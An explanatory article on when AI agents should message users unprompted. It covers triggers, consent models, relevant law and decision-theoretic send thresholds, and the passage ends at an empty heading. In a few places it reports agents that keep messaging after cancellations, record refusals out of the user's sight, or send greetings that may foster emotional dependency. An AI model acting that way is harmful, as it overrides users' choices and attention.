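# When an AI agent should contact a user unprompted

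## What unprompted contact is and how an agent comes to make it

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model memory and tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Most agents used to act only when a person typed an instruction. Many now also run in the background, where they read a user's email, calendar and accounts, and sometimes they message the user first. Unprompted contact is any message that an agent sends when the user has not just asked it something. This includes messages sent under a standing instruction, such as a summary every morning at eight.

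An unprompted message can save someone from missing a flight. It can also be a false alarm, interrupting an hour of concentration with news the user has no use for. Designers disagree about how an agent should handle this risk. Some want it to write only with permission, some want it to weigh the value of each message against the disruption, and some think a good assistant reaches out freely. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on how people respond to messages they did not ask for, which researchers have measured.

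The definition is deliberately wide. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower one, in which a system makes a proactive decision only if it could have stayed silent and it introduces something that the user's instruction did not already settle. A timer that the user set initiates contact, but it isn't proactive in this sense. The distinction is useful because a system running a timer makes no judgment that could be wrong. But the interruption takes the user's time, concentration and patience whoever chose the moment.

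### Four kinds of message

A reminder the user set is the least controversial kind of unprompted contact. The user chose the occasion and roughly the words, so it can go wrong only if circumstances change before it goes off. A report on a delegated task is nearly as uncontroversial. For example, a user asks the agent to book a table, and an hour later it writes that the restaurant is full. People may disagree about how many progress updates they want, but hardly anyone objects to hearing the result of work they asked for.

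Disagreement starts with alerts about something the agent noticed, such as a cancelled flight or a payment about to fail. Few people would want an agent to keep quiet about a cancelled flight, but people disagree about how important something must be to justify an alert, and who should decide. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the source code of twelve open-source agent projects and found different thresholds. The assistant GAIA acts unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not on things the user merely mentioned wanting to do. Another assistant, Sentient, has a model weigh each suggestion against what matters to the user, what the agent has already suggested and whether the moment is right.

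People disagree most about check-ins with no particular occasion. Miru, a companion app in the same study, treats a long silence as a reason to send a light greeting. Among assistants, an earlier version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a prompt that encouraged the model to send an occasional daytime message asking whether the user needed anything. Feng and colleagues argue that such messages are harder to refuse than poor reminders. A user can dismiss a reminder as unhelpful, but a greeting doesn't have to be helpful, so turning it down may feel like a rebuff. They inferred this from the code and did not observe users declining greetings. Their interviews with ten people who had built their own companions show why some want an agent to act without a task. One woman had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. Her agent, which she had set to wake on a timer,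 later searched the school's website without being asked, and she was moved.

Some messages are hard to classify as reminders or alerts. Suppose a user remarks that she ought to call her landlord, and two days later the agent asks whether she has. The message looks like a reminder, but she never requested one, so it counts as an alert. OpenClaw experimented with picking such follow-ups out of conversations, then removed the feature in version 2026.8.1. Its documentation page *Automation* now tells users to create explicit reminders instead.

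### From trigger to message

A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so once the user stops typing, something else has to trigger the call. Feng and colleagues write that code creates the occasion to act and the model decides what to do with it. In an invented example, Dana has an agent connected to her inbox and calendar, and her internet bill has just gone from $59 to $74 a month.

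The trigger can be a scheduled time, an incoming event or a periodic wake-up. OpenClaw supports all three. It can send a report at nine, start a run when an email arrives or another service calls, and wake the model at regular intervals, every 30 minutes by default, just to check whether anything needs attention. A periodic wake-up doesn't come with a reason to contact the user, as a scheduled task or an event does, so the model has to find one or stay silent, up to 48 times a day. In Dana's case, the trigger is an email that arrives at 10:10 on a Tuesday. If her agent didn't react to new mail, the 10:30 check would find it.

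Next, the agent reads connected data. The email contains an amount and a link, and nothing in it looks wrong. The agent can detect the increase only by comparing the amount with older statements. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a full pipeline for this step. The software discards irrelevant phone notifications, turns the rest into records with a source, a time and a degree of urgency, and attaches each record to an ongoing matter such as a trip or a purchase. Since a notification contains only what the app's maker chose to show, the software looks up more when it needs to. Dana's agent finds twelve statements for $59 each and a sign-up email promising a discount for the first year. It also finds that automatic payment runs on the 14th and that Dana is in meetings until noon. An error at this step carries into the later ones. If the older statements belong to Dana's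 mother's account, the agent will write a fluent message about an increase that never happened.

The model then drafts a candidate message. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark for proactive agents, tells the agent it tests that restating events or giving generic advice is not enough, and that it must look up missing facts and never invent them. "Your internet bill is ready" would fail because it only restates an event. A better draft tells Dana that the bill rose by $15 because the first-year discount ended, that the provider sells the same plan to new customers for $62, and that the agent can prepare a request for that price. Alibaba's pipeline does such low-risk preparation before it interrupts the user, and leaves payments, bookings and outgoing messages for the user to confirm.

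The agent must then send, hold or drop the draft. Alibaba's software proposes a task at once, puts it on a passive to-do list or suppresses it, depending on urgency, consequences, the strength of the evidence and the effort it would save the user. Those who favour weighing each message use a formula to make this choice. Dana's draft concerns $15 and nothing happens until the 14th, so holding it until noon won't hurt her. The draft could also wait for an evening digest, a set of messages delivered together at a fixed time. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in research work. At nine in the evening, an agent finds gaps in a paper while its user is busy with the main experiments, and it puts off the extra work until the user is asleep.

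A held message can become outdated before it is sent. In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) describes an assistant that learns of a job interview and prepares a good-luck message for the next morning. The user then says the interview is cancelled, but the message still goes out. Yang recommends checking every held message against the latest context before delivery and, for longer delays, storing only a time to reconsider instead of a drafted message. If Dana calls her provider at eleven, the agent should cancel its noon message.

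How reliably an agent stays quiet depends on whether code or the model makes the final decision. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours whatever the model proposes. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction to stop without notifying the user if a background run started by mistake, but no code enforces it. In dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on, the model has to write a specific code word to stay silent, and any other output goes straight to the user's phone, so the program may send an unwanted message even when it is working as designed.

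The last step is delivery through a channel such as a push notification, a chat message, an email, or a line in a digest. The default setting can determine whether the user receives anything at all. The earlier version of OpenClaw ran its periodic check but didn't send the result outside the program unless the user named a channel. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* documents the later design, in which a new installation sends the result to its owner as a direct message. The same change removed a filter against duplicates, so repeated updates can now get through. Dana's bill will still be in her inbox at the next wake-up, and the agent may tell her about it again unless it has kept a note that it already did.

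### Why the evidence comes from health reminders

There is little direct evidence on whether such messages help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes the question of when they should act unasked as "barely studied" and names two serious errors, intruding and failing to help when needed. Benchmarks test part of the skill of deciding when to act. *ProAgentBench* (2026) has agents judge from snapshots of a user's screen whether help is needed, and *HALO* puts them in a simulated environment. But *HALO* treats every checkpoint as independent of what the agent did before, so a twentieth message counts the same as a first, and it includes no user who could tire of the messages. Tang and colleagues conclude from their survey that accuracy on recorded data does not by itself predict whether an agent will help users in practice.

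Health researchers have spent more than a decade sending people messages they did not request at that moment and recording what happened next. Their programs use context to decide when to prompt someone to walk, take a pill or resist a cigarette. Tang and colleagues class these programs as a special case of proactive service. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* reports a trial among people with high blood pressure. Other trials cover text messages meant to lift mood and prompts aimed at many other habits.

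These trials also assign messages at random, so they are better evidence of a message's effect than ordinary usage records are. If Dana's agent writes about bills on the evenings when she sits down to pay them, its logs will record bills paid soon after messages, even if the messages did nothing. In most of these trials, people also signed up to reach a goal of their own, such as walking more, so the trial measures something they would call a benefit. One exception is a trial called SARA, which sent young people song lyrics and celebrity quotes and measured whether they filled in the researchers' daily survey.

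### The micro-randomized trial

A micro-randomized trial randomizes each person many times, whereas an ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to the treatment or the comparison group. At each decision point, a moment when the system could send a message, the trial randomly determines whether it sends one. Bidargaddi and colleagues, in *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support*, give the example of a daily medication reminder, which a four-month study could randomize more than 100 times per person.

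In a made-up example, a coin toss decides each evening, for 100 evenings, whether a forgetful patient gets a reminder to take a pill. The patient takes the pill on 44 of the 50 evenings with a reminder (88%) and 39 of the 50 without one (78%), so the reminder seems to add ten percentage points. Tiredness, travel and bad moods affect both sets of evenings equally except for chance differences, which shrink as more patients are added. Researchers can then compare early weeks with late ones to see whether the effect fades, or compare evenings at home with evenings out.

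The method was developed around HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks to inactive adults. In *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues planned five decision points a day, from the morning commute to after dinner, with a 40% chance of a suggestion at each, or 210 random draws per person over 42 days. During piloting, people left their phones in bags and coat pockets and missed about one suggestion a day, so the team raised the chance to 60%, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2022). The app made no draw when its sensors suggested that someone was driving or already walking. *Micro-randomised trial* (2021), a UK government guide, reports that 37 people stayed in the study and that a suggestion added an average of 35 steps in the next half hour, roughly twenty seconds of walking.

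Steps in the next half hour are a proximal outcome, one that researchers measure soon after the decision point. The HeartSteps team chose thirty minutes because it thought that fifteen might leave people too little time to act and that an hour would make a small effect hard to detect amid ordinary movement. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* uses a longer window, counting whether a person records a meal within two hours.

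The distal outcome is the lasting result that the messages are for. In HeartSteps, it was reaching and keeping up about 150 minutes of moderate activity a week. Qian and colleagues note that a proximal gain may not lead to the distal outcome, because the effect may be too weak, the assumed chain of causes may be wrong, or people may compensate, for example by walking after a suggestion and sitting more later. A micro-randomized trial is poorly suited to detecting this. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, reserves it for questions about short periods, such as the next three hours, and leaves results at month six to designs that vary treatment over weeks or months. For Dana, the proximal outcome might be whether she contacts her provider that day, while the distal outcome is what she pays over the year, and perhaps whether she still reads her agent's messages at the end of it.

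### How far the comparison reaches

The health trials mostly send stock messages. The mood trial, *Personalizing digital mental health*, drew each day from seven options, six categories of advice and one of no message. HeartSteps matched its suggestions to the weather and the user's location, but its designers had chosen the kinds of suggestion in advance. An agent writes a new message each time from private records. That message may suit its reader far better than a stock text, but it can also be wrong in ways a stock text cannot, as with the bill from the wrong account. The effect sizes in these trials, such as 35 steps, are therefore not estimates of the effect of an agent's message, which could be larger or smaller.

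The participants are also unusually willing. For *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol of a later HeartSteps study, people agreed to wear a tracker for at least ten hours a day for a year, and received compensation. They probably tolerated more than someone whose new phone arrives with an agent switched on. Klasnja and colleagues also point out that participants who find the suggestions annoying can snooze them and then no longer count as available, so later estimates rest increasingly on the people who did not mind. Both effects make the trials likely to understate annoyance, so evidence of harm in these trials deserves more weight.

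A walking study such as HeartSteps has one goal and can measure it in steps. An agent writes about bills, school trips and work, which have no common measure, and it has to choose among them. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an agent that detects three things almost at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user has not moved for hours. HeartSteps dealt only with the last of these, about three times a day, at times its participants had chosen. A trial like that can show whether people stop responding to walking suggestions, but not whether a walking suggestion at two o'clock makes the same person less likely to read a message from the school at three.

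## The view that an agent should write only with permission

The strictest view is that an agent should send nothing unprompted until its user has agreed to hear from it. Most people who argue for this work on consumer protection and digital rights, and they are thinking of apps that compete for attention. Researchers who build AI agents have adopted some of the same rules, such as quiet hours and a right to withdraw consent, usually without accepting the whole view.

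### The case for silence by default

One argument is that a person's attention belongs to that person. In 2023 members of the European Parliament called for a digital "right not to be disturbed" and for design practices such as turning notifications off by default, as EUbusiness reported. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asks in its position paper *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that features which encourage people to spend time or money be off by default and "only activated following explicit user choice". If attention belongs to the user, the sender has to get agreement first, and the user shouldn't have to hunt for the setting that stops the messages. This applies even when the message is useful, just as a neighbour should ask before letting himself in to fix a dripping tap.

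Both proposals target features that keep people in an app, and a warning about a bill is very different from an endless feed. The argument applies to agents only if deciding for someone else is wrong whatever the motive. Many people would accept that about a neighbour who is in the kitchen without permission but doubt it about a text message, which is much less intrusive.

Another argument is that unprompted messages take users' time but cost the developer almost nothing to send. If an agent sends each of its million users one message a day, and each message takes twenty seconds to read and dismiss, the users together lose more than 5,500 hours a day. None of that loss appears in the developer's accounts, and the developer may even gain if a few users open the app as a result. Annoyed users can mute the agent, which hurts the developer, but by then they have already lost the time.

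Regulators have begun to count such losses. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that a consumer law it has drafted could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from manipulative design to subscriptions, with no separate figure for notifications. The argument from users' losses also supports permission less directly than the argument from ownership does, because a cap on the number of messages would limit those losses too, without requiring consent.

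The remaining argument is about privacy. When Dana's agent writes that her internet bill has risen because a discount ended, she learns that it has compared twelve statements and opened an old sign-up email. If she connected her inbox only so that the agent could draft replies, she may feel watched. Other people may also see what the agent writes, for example if a notification that a clinic has moved Thursday's appointment appears while she is sharing her screen with colleagues.

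*Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), a paper on proactive phone agents, acknowledges that these agents need screenshots, user profiles and records of past interactions. It calls for explicit consent, for access to no more data than the agent needs, and for permissions that users can inspect and change at any time. It also says users should be able to turn off unprompted help for the whole phone or for a single app "without degrading passive query functionality", meaning that they should still get good answers to their own questions. If those answers got worse, users would be penalized for refusing unprompted help, and their consent to it would mean less.

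But an agent that sends no messages can read just as much as one that sends many, and its user will know less about what it reads. The privacy argument is therefore at least as much about permission to read as about permission to write. For the message itself, it supports the more modest rule of keeping private details out of the notification. The notification could mention only that there is news about a bill, and Dana could open the app for the rest.

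### Blanket, category and single-message consent

Permission can be broad or narrow. Under blanket consent, Dana taps "allow" once at sign-up and the agent may write about anything. Under consent by category, she allows only messages about her bills. Consent to a single follow-up covers one message about one matter and then expires, as when she asks the agent to request the $62 price from her provider and report the answer. The table shows what each kind of consent would allow in the following week.

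| Message the agent could send | Blanket consent | Consent for bills | Consent to one follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has agreed to $62 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The electricity bill has doubled | Yes | Yes | No |
| The provider is offering a television package | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A prescription is ready to collect | Yes | No | No |
| A greeting that asks how her week is going | Yes | No | No |

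Blanket consent takes the least effort, but Dana could hardly have been thinking of all five messages when she tapped the button. Someone who accepts that attention belongs to the user would say she agreed to very little.

Consent by category fits Dana's wishes better, but someone has to decide which category each message belongs to. A television package would change her bill, so a model inclined to write could file a message about it under bills. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents remember how their users like to be treated, sets the boundary by the user's goals. At its high setting for outreach, an agent may write about deadlines, changes and scheduled checks "tied to an existing user goal", and the instructions add that "Outreach is not permission to do unrelated work." The television package fails that test because Dana's goal is to pay less.

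At the low setting, the agent still writes the message it would have sent. The software saves the message for audit but never delivers it, so the user has to find out about the event on their own. A product could let users read this log. After a month, Dana could then see what she had missed and decide whether to allow another category.

Consent to a single follow-up is the easiest kind to define. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants on a simulated phone, uses a rule close to this. Once the user approves a task, the prompt allows the agent to write only when it has finished, when it finds the task impossible, or when the instructions are unclear. If the provider sells two plans at $62, for example, the agent has to ask which one Dana wants, so even this narrow permission can lead to more than one message.

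All three kinds depend on a reliable record of what the user agreed to. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* describes a simulation in which an agent asking for approval must list every action it proposes. A fixed program approves, declines or defers the request, and it gives no permission for actions it does not recognise. A language model then phrases the decision as the simulated user's natural reply. Because the software checks later actions against the recorded decision, a loosely worded reply cannot give the agent more freedom. Software for a real agent could likewise check Dana's stored permissions before each delivery, so that her remark that the agent has been a great help lately could not count as consent to daily greetings.

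### Quiet hours and withdrawal

Permission also needs limits on timing and a way to end it. Yang requires both in an assistant that starts conversations: "Autonomous contact must respect user authorization, quiet hours, and rate limits". Users must also be able to cancel contact that the system has planned but not yet made. If Dana withdraws her permission at eleven, her agent must cancel the message it is holding until noon. Yang lets the model decide content and tone, but a fixed program controls timing and authorizes delivery.

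However, another of Yang's requirements lets a developer limit how long the assistant may stay quiet, so Yang does not defend silence by default. Once the limit has passed, the next decision must produce a message as soon as quiet hours and the other outside rules allow. Yang wants this so that a conversation doesn't end for good after both sides say goodbye. On the permission view, the limit would be acceptable only if the user had switched it on, because it makes the mere passage of time a reason to write.

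In the *Foundations of Proactive Agents* simulation, a request for approval that arrives while the user is asleep receives no decision, so the agent can't treat silence as approval. A strict permission rule would also hold back a fraud warning at two in the morning. Someone who favours requiring permission can allow exceptions, provided the user chooses them.

Feng and colleagues found that, depending on the agent, the same "no" could lead to a short pause, a lasting change in what the agent suggests, or a change that holds only if the model follows an instruction. The companion N.E.K.O stops making contact for a while after the user says goodbye. In the assistant Leon, a model first has to classify the user's reply as a refusal or not, so it could mistake "not now, thanks" for a yes to a later message. Miru records refusals as information about how close the user and the companion are, and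 the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. Under the permission view, only a lasting change enforced by code, of these responses, counts as withdrawing consent. A stop button would trigger that change more reliably than a model's interpretation of a conversation.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have written several of these ideas into rules for advertisers, callers and social networks. Few of these rules apply to a personal agent that writes to its own user.

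In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires consent for automated texts to mobile phones. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule requiring callers to stop automated calls and texts once the recipient revokes consent, unless an exemption applies, according to Burr & Forman's *The FCC Delays Effective Date of TCPA Revoke-All Rule*. One part would require callers to treat a refusal of one type of message as a refusal of all their later messages, even on unrelated matters. On January 6, 2026, the FCC postponed that part until January 31, 2027. *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* (2026) reports that the postponement does not affect the rest of the rule.

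The FCC is reconsidering the postponed part because it may want to give people "more tailored control", in the words of Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Further Extends Effective Date for TCPA Revoke All Rule* (2026). The choice between blanket and category consent also arises when people withdraw consent. Suppose an airline texts Dana check-in reminders and gate changes, and she replies "stop" to a reminder. If her refusal covers everything, she may miss a gate change. If it covers only reminders, the airline can invent new categories and she has to refuse each one.

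These rules probably wouldn't apply to Dana's agent, because they cover calls and texts, and most agents use push notifications or chat messages. Even for texts, the Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, and an agent texting its owner doesn't need one. The rules are more likely to cover an agent that phones its user in a synthetic voice, since the FCC ruled in 2024 that the Act's consent requirement for artificial voices extends to AI-generated ones. Federal rules also forbid telephone solicitations before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. This would rarely apply to an agent, because a solicitation is a call or message that encourages a purchase, excluding those the recipient has agreed to.

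Article 13 of the European Union's 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for direct marketing by electronic mail, which includes text messages. A company doesn't need this consent to advertise its own products to existing customers if the products are similar to what they bought and they can easily object each time. A warning about Dana's bill isn't marketing, but a message recommending a broadband company that pays the agent's developer could well be.

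The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a newer EU proposal published on November 11, comes closer to addressing agents. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, and a companion proposal would amend the ePrivacy Directive. Parliament and the Council of member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that the draft Act and a separate draft on children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

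Article 17 of the draft covers features such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users turn off these features if their makers designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that they would. The Commission considered having such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, objects that this leaves the work to users. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed EU action, and it concerns features meant to hold attention, so it is weak evidence of how people feel about a warning from their own agent.

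ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe reading an absorbing book. This criticism is relevant to agents because a person who reads every useful alert is engaged and may be no worse off. It is a weaker objection to the permission view, which holds that the user should decide whether an agent writes, even if nobody is shown to be addicted.

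Under the draft, a greeting designed to bring a user back would be easier to challenge than a bill alert. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so the law could apply even when nobody buys anything. They leave open how well it would protect consumers when AI agents are involved. The draft also bans repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An agent that kept asking Dana to turn its alerts back on might break that rule. But the draft regulates traders, so it would probably not cover open-source software she runs for herself.

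The rules for minors are stricter. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms that children can use to protect children's privacy and safety, though it exempts the smallest companies (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest ways to comply, such as turning push notifications off by default where they contribute to excessive use (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). The guidelines cover a chatbot inside a social network but generally not a separate personal agent.

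Two American states have passed laws restricting night-time notifications to minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 forbids social media platforms from sending minors notifications about algorithmic feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California's Senate Bill 976, from the same year, covers the same hours and adds the school day, but on December 31, 2024, a federal judge blocked its limits on notifications. Both laws apply to services with addictive feeds, so a teenager's personal agent, which has no feed, could send a message at 3 a.m. without breaking either.

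Laws on companion chatbots deal more directly with software that writes first. New York's law, in force since November 2025, includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions in its definition of an AI companion. It requires companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to regularly remind users that the companion is not human, but it does not limit how often companions may write. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and also requires companions to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours during continuing use. Neither law forbids messages that urge the user to come back.

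The EU KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission on September 17, 2026, might restrict such messages. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would extend to general chatbots. A general assistant that told a lonely fifteen-year-old it had missed her could fall under this rule, though a reminder about her homework should not. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

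### Help that the user did not foresee

The main objection to requiring permission is that people can't agree in advance to help they don't foresee. Dana would never have thought to allow messages about discounts that run out after a year. If she had thought of it, she could have put the date in her calendar. The permission rule therefore seems to work best for messages about things she already expects, which are the ones she needs least.

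Consent by category partly solves this problem. Dana can ask to hear about anything that will cost her money without having to foresee the discount. If a category never occurred to her, the agent can show her the first message of that kind, such as the one about the bill, and ask whether she wants others like it. She then has a real example to judge by, which she didn't have at sign-up, and the agent interrupts her with this question only once per category.

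Asking Dana for permission to write is itself an unprompted message, unless the agent waits until she next opens a conversation. Waiting works for a bill due on the 14th but not for a flight cancelled overnight. The agent could ask at sign-up for permission to write whenever she would otherwise suffer a serious loss before she next opens the app. This is a reasonable solution, but the agent would then have to decide what counts as serious, which is some of the judgment that the permission rule was supposed to remove.

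Requests for consent can also become a nuisance. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that the EU's off switches will become like cookie banners, whose confusing choices frustrate people until someone proposes weakening the rules. An agent that asks about twenty categories of message could frustrate its user in the same way. It would help to ask only once about each category and to treat no answer as a no. The first case in each category should also be typical of later ones. Otherwise, a developer could get permission by having the agent report a cancelled flight, then use that permission to send hotel offers.

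Some users will never answer when asked whether the agent may write to them, or open the settings. If the agent is silent by default, these users receive no unprompted messages, including warnings they would have wanted. Defenders of the rule think this loss is tolerable because users can still ask the agent whether anything needs their attention. But someone going to bed before an early flight has no reason to ask, and if the flight is cancelled overnight, it may be too late to rebook by morning.

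## The view that each message should be weighed against its cost

On a second view, the agent should send a message when the expected benefit to the user exceeds the cost of interrupting them, and otherwise stay silent, whether or not the user approved that kind of message in advance. For example, it should message a user at two in the morning about a cancelled flight, because sleeping through the cancellation would hurt them far more than the interruption. The view comes from decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and many researchers who build proactive agents start from it.

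### From LookOut to attention-sensitive alerts

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied decision theory to software assistants in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper's main example is LookOut, a program that analysed each email a user opened and offered to put any meeting it mentioned in the calendar. A text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut could step in or wait, and the user could want help or not, so there were four possible outcomes, each with a value between zero and one. Those values determine the probability at which stepping in and waiting are equally good, and the program should step in only when its estimate is higher.

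Horvitz then added a third option, asking the user. A question bothers an uninterested user less than an appointment form that opens by itself, but it slows down a user who wanted the form. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants help is moderate, and the program needs two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. If nobody answered, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want help.

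*Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a companion paper by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel from the same year, extended the method to notifications. People check their email anyway, so an alert is worth only what the user gains by reading the message now instead of at the next check. Suppose that for every minute Dana delays reading a message, she loses six seconds later. An alert saves her six minutes if she would next check her email in an hour, but only thirty seconds if she would check in five minutes.

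The cost of an alert depends on what the user is doing, which the software has to infer from the calendar, typing and sounds in the room. Suppose an alert would set Dana back five minutes if she is writing a report and 0.2 minutes if she is browsing. If the two are equally likely, the expected cost is 2.6 minutes. Horvitz and colleagues tested how well their software scored the urgency of emails. One of them scored 200 emails by hand, and those scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the software's. They did not report measuring the cost of an alert to its reader, and later researchers have mostly had to guess it too.

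### The threshold for sending

The rule can be written with three quantities, all in minutes of the user's time. B is the benefit of a message the user wants, compared with what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent. I is the interruption cost, which the user pays for every message, wanted or not. F is the extra cost of a false alarm, such as the time spent checking a problem that turns out not to exist. If p is the probability that the user wants the message, sending it is better than silence when

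p(B − I) − (1 − p)(I + F) > 0

The first term is the expected gain from a wanted message and the second is the expected loss from an unwanted one. Multiplying out gives p(B + F) > F + I, so the agent should send when

p > (F + I) / (B + F)

Suppose a message would save Dana ten minutes if she wanted it, the interruption takes half a minute, and a false alarm wastes another two minutes. The agent should then write whenever the probability that she wants the message is above 2.5 divided by 12, or about 0.21, even if she probably doesn't want it. Just above that threshold, Dana would receive nearly four false alarms for every message she wanted, but the wanted message would still save more time than the false alarms wasted.

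This result depends heavily on the interruption taking little of Dana's time. If she is concentrating and loses five minutes to an interruption, the threshold rises to 0.58. At ten minutes it reaches 1, and the agent should stay silent even if it is certain that she wants the message.

### When to hold a message for a digest

Suppose an evening digest keeps nine of the ten minutes of benefit and reduces the interruption cost from 0.5 to 0.1, because Dana reads it when she has time. A false alarm still takes two extra minutes. The table shows the expected value of each choice in minutes.

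| Probability that Dana wants the message | Send now | Put in digest | Drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.3 | −1.0 | 0 | Drop |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0 | Digest |
| 60% | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0 | Send now |

With these numbers, the digest is best when p is between about 19% and 40%. A false alarm does the same harm whether it is sent now or in the digest, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Sending now is better than the digest only if p times the benefit lost by waiting exceeds the interruption time saved. Waiting loses one minute of benefit and saves 0.4 minutes of interruption, so p must exceed 40%. If a useless line in a digest takes only half a minute of Dana's time because she can skim past it, the digest is best when p is between 6% and 76%.

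The comparison also explains why the agent should hold some messages for the evening digest but not others. The news about Dana's internet bill loses nothing by waiting until evening, so the digest is better than an immediate message even if the agent is sure she wants to know. A gate change for a flight this afternoon will be useless by evening, so the agent should either send it now or drop it.

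A digest can also include messages that aren't worth sending alone. If the interruption cost is 0.5 minutes, none of five updates worth 0.4 minutes each should be sent separately. Together they are worth two minutes, so if one longer message takes 0.9 minutes of attention, Dana gains 1.1 minutes. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values can exaggerate the benefit, since several messages may concern the same matter.

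The agent can also wait for a better moment instead of a fixed hour. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey, describes a policy of Horvitz's called bounded deferral. The software holds an alert until the user is free or a maximum delay chosen by the user has passed. Horvitz and coworkers examined busy and free periods for 113 people over two days and suggested that the policy could reduce interruptions while keeping people informed of important news.

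*When2Talk* (2026) compared ways for an in-car agent to time its remarks. When the agent delayed a remark to suit the situation, it interrupted less and the remark stayed about as useful. Staying silent also reduced interruption in all three situations meant for silence, but it was more appropriate than speaking in only one of them, a mild slowdown. An agent that can only send or drop a message will therefore lose some information that it could have delivered later with little interruption.

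### Separate estimates of need and acceptance

Several systems from 2026 build this weighing into AI agents. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits the probability that a message is wanted into the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer of it. For example, a programmer may need help with a failing test but decline it while making another edit, and someone else may accept a suggestion they didn't need.

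PRISM's designers derive a rule under which the agent offers help when the probability of acceptance is at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Here C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN is the cost of failing to help, and p_need is the probability of need. If C_FN is twice C_FA, the agent requires a 36% chance of acceptance when need is 90% likely, and a 71% chance when need is only 20% likely. The formula assigns no cost to an accepted offer, so it will permit too many messages if even welcome ones interrupt. When need is certain, it is the same as the threshold above with I set to zero.

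When an estimate is close to the threshold, the model reasons longer before deciding. This happens in about 11% of cases, so the extra reasoning adds little delay overall.

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM, without live users, on 233 clips from ProactiveBench, a public set of event streams from coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether each situation called for help that the user would accept. When seven volunteers labelled a sample of 229 events, their majority vote matched the models' 89% of the time. About 23% of PRISM's offers were false alarms, compared with 28% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for GPT-4o, an older model. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest rival and had been used to train PRISM. When people were the judges, the rates were 26% for PRISM and 30% for DeepSeek-R1. PRISM still offered help in nearly all the cases that called for it.

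Using both estimates worked better than using either one alone. False alarms made up 62.5% of offers with the acceptance estimate alone and 29% with the need estimate alone. The researchers attribute the higher rate to people accepting helpful suggestions that come at the wrong time.

Other results are less encouraging for the formula. Before training, the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often events actually happened. Using them, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the chances to help, while the threshold based on need caught 72% and produced more false alarms. A developer who can't estimate probabilities well may do better with a simpler rule. According to an appendix, all reported results used a different threshold, one that rises as need becomes more certain, which is the reverse of the derived rule. The results therefore don't test the formula,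 though they do show that a trained model can make fewer false alarms.

### Weighing help against interruption over time

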